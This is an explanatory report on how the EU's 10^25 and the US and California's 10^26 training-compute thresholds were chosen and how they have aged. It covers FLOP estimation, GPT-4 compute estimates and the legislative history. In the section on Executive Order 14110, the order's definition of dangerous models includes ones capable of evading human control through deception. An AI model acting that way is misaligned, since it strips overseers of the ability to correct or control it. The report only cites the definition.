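# How the 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP thresholds chosen in 2023 have aged

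## What the two thresholds measure and what it means for them to age

Compute thresholds are legal rules that put AI models under extra scrutiny if their training took more than a stated number of arithmetic operations. Models trained with less compute are usually exempt from that scrutiny. The two best-known thresholds date from late 2023. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which set a threshold of 10^26 operations, on 30 October, and negotiators of the European Union's AI Act agreed on 10^25 in December. California's legislature later used the American figure in its own bills.

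Neither number has changed since 2023, but training runs have grown and developers have learned to get more capability out of each operation. The thresholds have aged in the sense that the models on either side of the European line (10^25) and the American line (10^26) are no longer the ones the drafters had in mind.

Lawmakers wanted to single out models that might be dangerous, and they used training compute, the total number of operations that go into training a model, as a measurable proxy. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2025) defend this proxy because it roughly follows performance and a developer can estimate it before training starts. They concede that compute misses some risks altogether, and argue that a threshold should serve as a filter that prompts a closer look, with some mechanism for updating it. Such a filter can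 catch models the rule was not meant for (over-inclusion) or miss models it was meant for (under-inclusion).

### Counting operations

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that a computer stores as a string of digits and an exponent. Chip makers advertise FLOP per second, which is a rate, while the laws set their thresholds as a total number of FLOP. Pistillo and colleagues compare the total to the distance a car has travelled, so the chip's rating corresponds to the car's speed.

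Faster hardware does not change the number of operations in a training run of a given size, but it does change who can afford to reach a threshold. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took 90 to 100 days to train. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could complete 23 runs of that size in a month. Each of those runs would use the same total number of operations as the original and have the same legal position.

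Some operations take much more chip time than others. *Report on frontier model training*, an essay on the economics of large models, objects to FLOP as a metric because chips handle short, imprecise numbers far faster than long ones. The operations best suited to machine learning can run up to thirty times faster than traditional 32-bit arithmetic, according to the essay. This matters more for comparing chips than for the thresholds, since training a given model on a given body of text takes about the same number of operations whatever the number format. The American order avoided part of the problem by counting "integer or floating-point operations", while the European text mentions only floating-point operations.

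For a language model, anyone who knows two facts can approximate the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments that make up its training text. The factor of 6 is the approximate number of operations training takes per parameter for each token. Processing the token uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters then takes about twice as many operations, or four more per parameter.

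GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has about 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Multiplying 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion gives 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a thirtieth of the European threshold and a three-hundredth of the American one. OpenAI's paper on the model, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), uses the unrounded 174.6 billion parameters and gets 3.14 × 10^23. The calculation leaves out attention, the step in which the model relates tokens to one another, because it typically adds less than 10%. The gap is similarly small for a later model, a Swiss one with 70 billion parameters. *Apertus* (2025) puts its training on 15 trillion tokens at 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP, and the same rule gives 6.3 × 10^24, about 7% less.

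In newer mixture-of-experts models, only a few blocks of parameters handle any given token, so the active parameter count is much smaller than the total. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, lists one such model, Trinity Large, with 400 billion total parameters, 13 billion active parameters and 17 trillion training tokens. The rule gives 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP using active parameters, far below the European threshold. Mistakenly using all 400 billion parameters would give 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the threshold.

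The rule also covers only pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a mass of text. In reinforcement learning, the model produces practice answers and learns from how well they score, and producing those answers also takes compute. For that phase, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses a factor of 8 instead of 6, or 10 if a second, reference copy of the model also evaluates the answers. European law counts these later phases. Recital 111 of the AI Act, in the copy hosted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, includes pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning in cumulative compute. An outsider who estimates compute from parameters and pretraining tokens therefore gets only a lower bound on the legal figure, which may be a good deal higher.

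### Estimating what developers do not disclose

Many developers of leading models publish neither parameter counts nor training token counts. Most public estimates of those models' training compute come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a database of AI systems. Its *Estimation* page explains the methods its staff use. When they can, they count operations from the model's design. Otherwise, they multiply the number of chips by the training time, each chip's peak speed, and utilisation, which is the share of peak speed the chips reach. Utilisation in large training runs is typically 30–50%.

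Developers use the hardware method themselves. *EngGPT2* (2026) uses it to classify a European model under the AI Act. Pretraining took about 235,000 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s, which ran at 21% of their peak of 312 trillion operations per second. Smaller training phases brought the total to 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP, so the developers concluded that the systemic-risk duties did not apply. An outsider who knew only the chip-hours and assumed the usual utilisation would have overstated the pretraining figure by a factor of about 1.4 to 2.4. That error is harmless for a model this small, but it could change the classification of a model near the threshold.

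When even the hardware is unknown, Epoch AI's researchers estimate compute from test scores. They fit a curve of score against compute for models with known totals, then read the unknown total off the curve. When they tested this method on models whose compute they knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the method estimated 1.5 × 10^25, which wrongly put it above the EU's 10^25 threshold.

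People usually judge both thresholds against GPT-4, whose compute is also an outsider's estimate. In its technical report, OpenAI declined to give details of "hardware, training compute, dataset construction, training method, or similar", as quoted on the LifeArchitect page *GPT-4*. In July 2023, Patel and Wong (2023) published *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, using information they said they had gathered from many sources. A day later, a news item on Longport (2023) relayed their figures of about 25,000 A100 chips running for 90 to 100 days at a utilisation of 32% or somewhat more, for a total of about 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP. These figures are consistent with each other, since 25,000 chips running for 95 days at a third of peak speed would perform about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

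Epoch's own figure is also 2.1 × 10^25, commonly rounded to 2 × 10^25, but the match doesn't confirm the estimate because both figures very probably come from the same leak. Epoch says it relied on secondhand reporting about hardware and duration. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025), which draws on Epoch's data, gives the run as 57 million chip-hours, which is exactly 25,000 chips for 95 days.

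Epoch's documentation gives GPT-4 as an example of its "Speculative" grade, which means a 90% interval extending a factor of 31 in either direction. Taken literally, that puts GPT-4's training compute between 7 × 10^23 and 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP, so it could be above or below either threshold. But the grade describes the least certain of three entries (compute, parameters and dataset size), so it may overstate the uncertainty in compute. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) puts the general uncertainty in chip-hours at a factor of three, which would place GPT-4 between 7 × 10^24 and 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

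A rough cross-check depends at most partly on the leak. Starting from GPT-3 and assuming growth of four to five times a year, Epoch AI would have expected the largest model of March 2023 to take between 1 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP. That growth rate comes from data that include GPT-4, which weakens the check. Using only data from before GPT-3, Epoch AI would have had to allow for growth of three to seven times a year, which gives a range of roughly 7 × 10^24 to 7 × 10^25 FLOP.

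GPT-4 is above the European threshold and below the American one, though the second claim is safer. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* estimates that a developer's total compute for a model, including experiments, is 1.2 to 4 times that of the final training run. Even at four times, the central estimate for GPT-4 would be 8.4 × 10^25 FLOP, still below the American threshold. The central estimate for the final run alone is only about twice the European threshold. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, more than a year before the US and EU settled on their thresholds.

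### The rules that use the numbers

The four most important legal texts are the EU's AI Act, the American executive order, California's first bill, SB 1047, and the state's later law, SB 53. The AI Act's threshold is still 10^25 FLOP, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the European Commission's online copy of the provision as consolidated on 27 July 2026. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above that figure has "high impact capabilities", which makes it a model with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will, according to the recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Pistillo and colleagues trace what happened to the executive order and SB 1047. SB 53 kept the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP and put its heavier duties on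 large companies.

| Text | Date | Number | Added money test | Duty triggered | Present status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Adopted June 2024 | 10^25 | None | Notify the Commission; extra duties for systemic risk | In force, number unchanged |
| Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | 10^26 | None | Report to the federal government | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | Introduced February 2024 | 10^26 | Training compute worth over $100 million | Safety protocol and means of shutdown | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
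| California SB 53 | Signed September 2025 | 10^26 | Developer's yearly revenue over $500 million, for the heavier duties | Publish safety information; report serious incidents | Took effect in January 2026 |

The EU threshold is less rigid than it looks in the table, because the Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as one with systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Under the Act's Annex XIII, also on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Commission must weigh the number of parameters, the data and the kinds of input and output the model handles, as well as compute. SB 1047 also had a lower threshold for fine-tuned models. It would have covered a model made by fine-tuning a covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

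### Four tests for an ageing number

Whether a threshold has aged well depends on what people expect it to do. Critics and defenders of these thresholds have argued mostly about four questions.

1. Does the line still catch the frontier, meaning the most capable models in existence at a given date?
2. Does it spare models well behind the frontier?
3. What can the models it misses do?
4. Can lawmakers change the number in time?

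The largest training runs keep growing, but the most capable model need not come from the largest run, so a compute threshold can miss it. Epoch AI argues that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, because OpenAI put its effort into the phases after pretraining. Whether a threshold still spares models behind the frontier depends on how many other developers have crossed it. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) observed that once one developer reaches a given scale, others follow at an increasing rate, and suggested that thresholds may have to rise to stay focused on the cutting edge. Finding out what models below the threshold can do requires testing them on general ability and on specific hazards. Article 51 lets the Commission amend the EU threshold by delegated act, a legal instrument that alters specified details of an EU law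 without a new law. An American state has to pass another statute to change its threshold, unless the existing one provides a shortcut.

A single threshold can be too broad and too narrow at the same time. Suppose a legislature sets its threshold at the compute used in the largest training run of the day. Suppose also that the largest runs grow fourfold a year, the rate Rahman and colleagues use in their projection, and, purely for illustration, that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, so that reaching a given capability takes a third of the compute it took a year earlier. After two years, the largest run is sixteen times the threshold, and a developer who has only just crossed it must comply despite using a sixteenth of the leader's compute. Another developer can match the model that originally defined the threshold with a ninth of the compute, and so be exempt.

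Changing the threshold cannot resolve both complaints. Raising it exempts developers who are far behind the leader, but it also exempts more models that equal or surpass the one the legislature first worried about. Lowering it does the reverse. The choice depends on whether the law is meant to cover the leaders in a given year or a fixed level of capability that stays dangerous however many developers reach it. Article 51 does not fully settle this. It requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to "reflect the state of the art", and gives algorithmic improvements and increased hardware efficiency as examples of what might make that necessary. Better algorithms are a reason to lower a threshold meant to capture a fixed level of capability, while more efficient hardware is a reason to raise one meant to capture the leaders, because it puts large training runs within reach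 of more developers.

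## Why European lawmakers chose 10^25

The EU settled on 10^25 only in the last days of the negotiations over the AI Act. In June 2023 the European Parliament had voted for strict duties on every large general-purpose model, regardless of training compute. By 28 November governments were considering a draft with a threshold of 10^26, and nine days later the figure was 10^25. Officials have since explained what the threshold is for, but it is much less clear why they cut it by a factor of ten.

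### From duties on every model to duties on a few

To pass the Act, the Parliament had to agree with the Council, which represents the member states' governments. The two started far apart and negotiated with the European Commission, the EU's executive, in meetings called trilogues. The Council had adopted its position in December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and wanted to regulate general-purpose AI only in high-risk uses. Kutterer (2024) points out in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* that developers could have escaped those rules by excluding high-risk uses in their usage policies.

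The Parliament's position of 14 June 2023 covered every foundation model, meaning a large model that other companies can adapt to many tasks. Article 28b, reprinted in The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), would have required providers to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy, involve independent experts in their testing, and register each model in an EU database. Compute played only a small part. The Parliament wanted a new AI Office to issue guidelines on what counts as a "large training run", but it did not specify a number. Bas (2023) remarked in *RCG Position Paper* that such guidelines would matter most if the thresholds had regulatory consequences.

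That autumn the negotiators moved towards tiers. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), after the trilogue of 24 October they seemed close to agreeing on stricter duties only for the most powerful models, which would mainly affect leading developers outside Europe. The Parliament gave up its uniform rules. Spain, which held the Council's rotating presidency, presented a draft on 5 November. Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei, the members of the Parliament in charge of the file, prepared a reply with four preliminary criteria for "high-impact" models. IAPP's *AI Act co-rapporteurs to pitch 'high-impact' criteria* mentions that these contained firm thresholds.

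The Future Society, a non-profit that wanted stricter rules, reported that thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26 FLOP were under debate. Kutterer gives the same range but cites The Future Society for it, so the two are not independent. A threshold of 10^21 would have covered a model trained with a three-hundredth of GPT-3's compute. Bas, writing in October for an organisation concerned with global catastrophic risks, proposed an initial threshold of 10^24, which by his count seven existing models exceeded. He thought a lower threshold would be harder to enforce and would cover models that posed less risk. He also expected the right threshold to fall as algorithms improved and to rise as regulators came to understand older models and could stop worrying about them.

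In mid-November the tiered approach nearly collapsed. On 18 November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper proposing a code of conduct for foundation models instead of rules in the Act (summarised in Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*). The Parliament's negotiators were willing to accept a code but insisted on binding rules for models with systemic risk (Agence Europe, *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*).

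The Spanish presidency set out its compromise on 28 November, about a week before the final trilogue, in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). All general-purpose models would carry light duties, and models with systemic risk would carry more. The presidency proposed two numerical tests for systemic risk. A provider would have to notify the Commission if training its model took more than 10^26 operations, the American figure, or if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU had access to the model. A provider whose model met either test could still argue that the model posed no systemic risk.

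### The drop from 10^26 to 10^25

The final trilogue began on 6 December. Baccini (2023) reported on 7 December that, after 22 hours of talks, the negotiators had agreed in principle on foundation models but not on police uses of AI. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023), citing the news site Euractiv, says the compromise text included a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The negotiators reached a political deal on the whole Act on 8 December.

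The November draft had two numerical triggers. By 7 December, the negotiators had raised the compute threshold tenfold, and having 10,000 business users no longer put a model in the category by itself. Kutterer, who worked from a leaked copy of the 7 December text, lists the user count among the factors the Commission may consider when it decides whether to designate a model.

Neither the November draft nor Kutterer's article gives a reason for the lower number. Kutterer notes that a Commission proposal guided the deal but was not public when she wrote in January 2024. She also finds it unclear how the European figure relates to a July 2023 paper that gave 10^26 as an example of a threshold for dangerous capabilities. Anything more about the negotiators' motives is inference, but The Future Society's count of private-sector models in December 2023 gives some idea of what each threshold would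 have meant.

| Possible threshold | Who put it forward | Models above it in December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | Spanish presidency, 28 November | 0 |
| 10^25 | Compromise text, 7 December | 2, with one developer still to confirm |
| 10^24 | Bas, October | 10 |

The two models above 10^25 were GPT-4, going by the usual outside estimate, and, subject to confirmation, one from Inflection, an American start-up.

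The negotiators plausibly wanted a threshold that GPT-4 exceeded. The November draft already defined high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models. GPT-4 met that definition if any model did, but no existing model would have met a compute test set at 10^26. This mattered less in November, when a popular model could still have qualified through its number of business users. Once that trigger was removed, a threshold of 10^26 would have left the new category empty until someone trained a much larger model or the Commission designated one. 10^25 was the only round power of ten that covered the most advanced model and almost no others. This explanation fits the wording of the law well, but it is inferred from the drafts, which don't record any negotiator making this argument.

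Lawmakers may have had a more cynical motive, which was to protect European companies, above all the French start-up Mistral. A TechCrunch report reposted by AIPressRoom describes a push, led by Mistral, to exempt foundation models altogether. But a threshold of 10^24 would also have spared the European models of 2023, including Mistral's, at least for the time being. The Future Society lists six developers with models between 10^24 and 10^25 (Anthropic, Baidu, Google, Inflection, Microsoft and OpenAI), and none of them is European. The higher number did leave European developers more room to grow, which may have helped to win over Paris and Berlin. When asked about Mistral after the deal, Spain's secretary of state Carme Artigas did not cite compute but said the company would probably escape the controls for now because it was still in a research and development phase.

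### How Article 51 uses the number

In the Act, the threshold of 10^25 training operations is a shortcut within a longer procedure, not a finding that any model above it is dangerous. The procedure begins with a definition.

A general-purpose model is classed as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities". As in the November draft, these are capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. The standard is relative, so it rises whenever a developer releases a better model, and it doesn't refer to any particular skill, such as helping someone make a weapon. In its draft, the Spanish presidency justified the special treatment of leading models on the grounds that their outputs "may not be known and understood" when developers build and release the models.

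The definition of systemic risk refers back to the same capabilities, describing it as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models. *Top 10 impacts EU AI Act obligations general purpose models* quotes this wording and calls it circular at first glance. Kutterer makes the same complaint, using the risks OpenAI listed for GPT-4 as an example. They include disinformation, bias and help with weapons, but most had already appeared in smaller models, so it is hard to tell which would count as specific to the most advanced ones.

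Lawmakers also needed a way to identify models with such capabilities. Article 51 provides for "technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks", but in 2023 there was no settled set of these. The presumption based on compute fills that gap. In recital 111, part of the explanatory text before the articles, lawmakers describe compute as one of the relevant approximations for what a model can do.

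Article 52 lets the provider contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission, by arguing that its model, "exceptionally" and because of its specific characteristics, presents no systemic risk. If the arguments don't convince the Commission, the model stays in the category. The burden of proof is on the provider, which is sensible because the provider knows the model best. Kutterer likens the procedure to the EU's Digital Markets Act, under which large platforms can dispute their designation as gatekeepers, whereas under the Digital Services Act a platform has to go to court. She suspects that lawmakers allowed a rebuttal because they knew so little about the risks specific to very capable models.

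The Commission can designate models below 10^25 as systemic risks, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The factors in Annex XIII grew out of a shorter list in the November draft, which covered the number of parameters or the size of the dataset, the cost of training, and benchmark results. The negotiators then added how widely people and businesses use the model. Reach also appears in recital 111, which *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025) quotes to show that "significant impact on the internal market" can be a ground for treating a model as a systemic risk. The law firm Pinsent Masons describes the Commission's discretion as broad, but unlike an automatic rule, this power requires the Commission to notice the model and then make the case against it.

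The Spanish presidency and the Parliament disagreed about the form of the Commission's power to change the number, now in Article 51(3). The presidency wanted implementing acts, which a committee of member-state representatives has to examine, and told governments that it intended to insist on them. The Parliament preferred delegated acts, which the Commission adopts itself unless the Parliament or the Council objects, and the final law uses these. The law's two examples of developments that might call for a change, better algorithms and more efficient hardware, come from the November draft. The presidency wrote them when the threshold was still 10^26, so they are not evidence of why the negotiators later settled on 10^25.

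### What officials said the number was for

The European Commission says in its published questions and answers on the Act that the threshold is there to "capture the most advanced models". It adds that only a handful of companies currently develop such models, and that training one costs tens of millions. It also says that the models in the category may change as the state of the art advances and as society adapts to more advanced AI. Including adaptation implies that a model could leave the category without becoming any less capable, because people had learned to live with models like it. On this account, the law is meant to keep covering the leading models, so the threshold should rise as they advance.

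The Commission wrote this to explain a law that already existed, so it is weaker evidence of what the negotiators were thinking on the night of 6 December. Its officials spoke to journalists on 11 December, three days after the deal. According to TechCrunch's *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time*, they called 10^25 an "initial threshold" and said the Commission would be able to update it. They also expected to combine it eventually with other benchmarks that a new expert body would help develop. In recital 111, the lawmakers likewise provide for an initial threshold and want it adjusted as technology and industry change. This suggests that neither the Commission nor the lawmakers meant 10^25 to stand alone for years.

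The officials did not make clear which models the threshold covered. After the same briefing, Techzine's *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply with strictest AI Act* complained that it was "completely unclear" for whom the stricter rules were intended. Deutsch (2023), in *Here's how the EU will regulate AI tools like OpenAI's ChatGPT*, reported on 9 December that, according to experts, only GPT-4 would qualify automatically. Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European New School of Digital Studies, thought that GPT-4, potentially Google's Gemini, and "perhaps one or two other models" qualified. The Future Society counted GPT-4 and possibly a model from Inflection.

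These estimates agree on GPT-4 and differ only on one to three others, so the press reports support the Commission's account that the threshold was meant for the leaders. The estimates aren't fully independent, though, because Hacker relied on The Future Society, and all such counts depended on what outsiders could piece together about undisclosed training runs. The unit also caused confusion. Deutsch gave the threshold as operations "per second", and a footnote in Kutterer's article defines FLOPs as a measure of processing speed, although the law counts the total number of operations.

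### Objections at the time

The three governments that opposed binding rules did not object to 10^25 in particular. *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk* (Kohn and van Neerven, 2023) explains that Germany and France, with Italy's support, wanted to spare their domestic AI companies, chiefly Mistral and the German firm Aleph Alpha, some of the regulation. Kelly, in *European AI startups risk being “regulated out of existence”*, reports that the trade association DigitalEurope welcomed the three governments' joint paper for a more principled reason. It believed the Act should stick to its original subject, high-risk uses, and did not have to regulate every new technology. If that is right, no threshold is correct, because the Act should regulate the hospital or bank that uses the model.

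To address the worry about cost, The Future Society estimated that complying with the Parliament's June rules, the heaviest on offer, would add 0.42% to the investment behind a model at 10^25 FLOP and 1.34% at 10^24. The percentages are small partly because the investment includes buying the chips. Even without hardware, the compliance cost for a model at 10^24, about €820,000, would be only 2% of the assumed labour costs. The weaker assumption is the labour cost of €41 million a year, which The Future Society derived from OpenAI's spending on staff. For a start-up with a few dozen employees, €820,000 would have been a much larger share of labour costs.

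Google objected to using compute as the measure. In a paper it sent to policymakers in October, *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023), it argued that compute tracks capability only while a model's design, training method and data stay the same, and in practice all of them keep changing. Small models such as Meta's LLaMA and Mistral 7B were already surprisingly good, and a developer could also train a small model to imitate a large one. A compute threshold would therefore miss models that were less powerful but unsafe. Google also argued that two models with equal compute would clearly differ in safety if one developer had cleaned the data and tested the model carefully and the other had done neither.

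The example of the two models is a weaker objection than it looks. Crossing 10^25 obliges a developer to evaluate its model and reduce the risks. Careful developers will have done most of this already, so the law can cover them along with careless ones without adding much to their work. The point about changing methods is more serious because it concerns whether the law identifies the right models. Google proposed classifying models by their test results instead, but it conceded that such tests were "not commonly established or defined" and wanted to leave their development to voluntary codes. Lawmakers who needed a criterion in December 2023 could hardly have used such tests, but they could use compute because it was measurable.

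Hacker (2023) thought the threshold was too high from the start. His *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results*, dated 10 December, called for 10^24 FLOP, so as to include models already on the market such as GPT-3.5, Claude and Bard. He argued that these models already showed systemic risks, and that risks to safety and cybersecurity at that scale were too grave to leave to self-regulation. He also argued that placing duties on developers made economic sense, because correcting a fault once in the model is cheaper than correcting it in a thousand products that use the model. He went much further on open-weight models, recommending a ban on releasing the weights of highly capable ones, because people can easily strip out a model's safeguards once they can download it. His example threshold for the ban was 10^23 FLOP, which is less than the compute used to train GPT-3.

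Hacker offers little evidence that GPT-3.5 and its peers posed systemic risks, and his proposed threshold of 10^24 conflicts with the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, which requires a model to match the most advanced models. GPT-3.5 did not meet that definition in December 2023, because GPT-4 was clearly better. With a threshold of 10^24, the law would have presumed high-impact capabilities in a group of models that mostly lacked them by that definition. His real disagreement was with the choice to define the category by the leading models instead of a fixed level of capability.

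He wanted the Commission to make the change itself, by delegated act. It has not done so. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to updating the number, although experts and EU governments had urged it to.

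## Why Washington and Sacramento chose 10^26

The US threshold was ten times higher than the European one because it was meant to cover different models. EU negotiators probably wanted a category that included GPT-4. The Biden administration wanted to be notified about the models that would come after GPT-4, and California's legislators later adopted its figure, which exempted the models already on the market. There is reasonable evidence for the administration's aim. It is much less clear how it chose 10^26, although a group of researchers had used that figure as an example a few months earlier.

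### An example figure in a white paper

The example comes from *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 white paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues on how governments might regulate models that could severely endanger public safety. In an appendix, the researchers tried to define such models precisely enough for a law. They wanted developers to know before training whether the rules would apply, because the rules might cover training as well as release. But nobody could rigorously predict which planned models would be dangerous, and as far as the researchers could tell, no broadly capable model was yet dangerous enough to qualify.

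They suggested 10^26 FLOP as a way round this. A regulator could presume that any foundation model above that threshold might be dangerous and exempt every model below it, so that small companies and universities would know they had nothing to do. The exemption needs more justification than the presumption, because the regulator has to believe that every model below the threshold has "no reasonable probability" of being dangerous, rather than only that danger becomes more likely with scale.

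Anderljung and colleagues were tentative about both uses. They wrote that they had no definite recommendation, and they put "(say)" before the number when they proposed the exemption. In their view, no models were known to be dangerous, so they could not have derived the number from the compute of such models. They estimated that training with 10^26 FLOP would cost nearly $100 million or more in compute alone. They considered it an advantage of compute thresholds that developers who can afford that much compute can usually afford to comply as well.

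They also foresaw that better algorithms would make models just below a fixed threshold more likely to be dangerous every year. They suggested a threshold that falls by formula as new models do better on standard benchmarks, much as American laws adjust dollar amounts for inflation. Another worry was that a developer might release an open-weight model trained with less compute than the threshold, and someone else might train it further until the total passed 10^26 FLOP. One possible answer was minimal requirements for releasing models with a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold's compute, which would have covered some models at 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP.

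Anderljung and colleagues also considered a definition with no fixed number. A regulator could cover only models likely to outperform the best ones already shown to be safe, so each new model that passed its tests would raise the threshold. But a model trained with less compute and data than its safe predecessor can still be riskier if its developer used a better algorithm.

### The voluntary commitments

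The White House used a relative standard of this kind in the same month. Several leading AI companies promised to test new models for dangers such as help with weapons and cyberattacks, protect unreleased weights, and publish reports on what the models could do. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) limited the model-specific promises to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which included GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Titan.

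The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023), a Washington think tank, pointed out that none of these promises would apply to a new model as capable as GPT-4 or to narrow systems. CNAS still thought that models beyond the frontier were an important group to regulate, and it cited the white paper in support. Two CNAS staff members had helped write that paper.

In September the administration announced a second round of commitments with a different scope. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) applied to models more powerful than the company's own previous best. This covered less capable models than the first round did, since a company well behind OpenAI would have to test its next model even if GPT-4 was clearly better. But both rounds excluded models the companies had already released.

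"More powerful overall" is workable in a promise, where each company judges its own models. It is much harder to enforce, especially before training, when there is no model to compare. In October the administration moved from promises to compulsory reporting and needed a condition that officials could check. They could check a count of operations, which is probably why it replaced the relative standard.

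### What the executive order required

President Biden's order of 30 October concerned what it called dual-use foundation models. The White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defined these as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Examples of these tasks include making it much easier for non-experts to produce biological or other weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model also qualified if someone could easily modify it to do these things, and safeguards against misuse did not exempt a model.

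Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make companies report to the Commerce Department any training under way or planned, how they protected the model weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous behaviour. Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, said on a Washington AI Network (2024) podcast the following June that the order "doesn't limit what they can develop". But companies had to make sure that what they built was safe, he said, and give the government much more detailed test results than they published under the voluntary commitments.

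A company cannot report a planned model under a definition that depends on the finished model's performance. Section 4.2(b) therefore required the Commerce Secretary to set technical conditions for reporting, after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, and to "update as needed on a regular basis". The 10^26 threshold was a legal placeholder that applied only until the Secretary set those conditions. The order did not include the kind of formula for lowering the threshold that Anderljung and colleagues had suggested, so any change required officials to act.

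The order also set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as gene and protein sequences. That is a thousandth of the general threshold and about a third of the compute used for GPT-3, and developers of biological models have since crossed it. A model could exceed this threshold without meeting the order's own definition, which requires tens of billions of parameters. By the usual rule, a model with 7 billion parameters reaches 10^23 FLOP after 2.4 trillion tokens. The interim condition applied to "any model" above the threshold, which suggests that the developer would have had to report such a model anyway.

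The order does not explain why the biological figure was a thousand times lower. The drafters evidently thought that the kind of data could matter as much as the amount of compute. A model trained on genetic sequences may help someone design a pathogen even if it cannot write an email. But the drafters do not seem to have had firm evidence of how dangerous such models were. In the same order, Biden told the Defense Secretary to commission a National Academies study of how models trained on biological data could increase biosecurity risks. The figure looks like a precaution until such studies were finished.

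Section 4.2(b) also covered computing clusters, which it measured in operations per second. Anyone who acquired or owned a cluster in a single data centre, with fast connections between its machines and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, had to report its location and total computing power. Such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about twelve days at full speed, or in 23 to 39 days at the usual utilisation of 30–50%. It could therefore train a model at the general threshold in roughly a month, and the government would learn about it even if its owner had not yet planned a model.

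Biden directed the Commerce Secretary to propose rules for foreign customers of American cloud companies, with a narrower interim test. A training run counted only if it took more than 10^26 operations and ran on a cluster of at least a specified size. A foreign developer who spread the same training over smaller clusters would not have met the test.

### Evidence of what officials intended

The most direct evidence about the choice of 10^26 is a remark by an unnamed official. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order* repeats it from *Time*, which heard it from someone present at a briefing on the order. According to that person, the official said that "current models wouldn't be captured" but that the leading models of the next generation probably would be. This thirdhand remark explains the threshold's aim but not how anyone arrived at the number.

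The figures in the order fit the remark well. The training threshold was nearly five times the usual estimate of the compute used for GPT-4. If the largest training runs kept growing four to five times a year, one would reach the threshold about a year after GPT-4's release in March 2023, within months of the order. The separate threshold for computing clusters was also well above what existed for GPT-4, which OpenAI reportedly trained on chips with a combined peak of 7.8 × 10^18 operations per second, about a thirteenth of that threshold. The voluntary commitments of July had already set their boundary just above the best released models.

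Developers disclosed so little that companies' lawyers could not be sure whether the order covered any existing model. The law firm Morrison Foerster called this an unanswered question but expected it to become moot once the Commerce Secretary updated the conditions.

It is less clear who proposed the number. The white paper is an obvious candidate, since it discussed the same kind of model and used the same number less than four months earlier. But 10^26 is also the first power of ten above GPT-4's training compute, so anyone who wanted to exempt existing models and cover the next ones could have reached it independently.

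In a September 2024 letter on the Senate Commerce Committee's website (2024), Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican opponent of the order, alleged that the research organisation RAND "apparently had an outsized role" in drafting it, particularly section 4, which contains the thresholds. RAND's spokesperson had described its contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz's account needs some caution because he was attacking the order for favouring established AI companies. Even if he was right about RAND's influence, that would not mean RAND chose 10^26.

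### California adopts the number

When Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, he used the federal threshold but attached much heavier duties to it than Biden's reporting requirement. The final bill also included a $100 million test for the cost of training compute.

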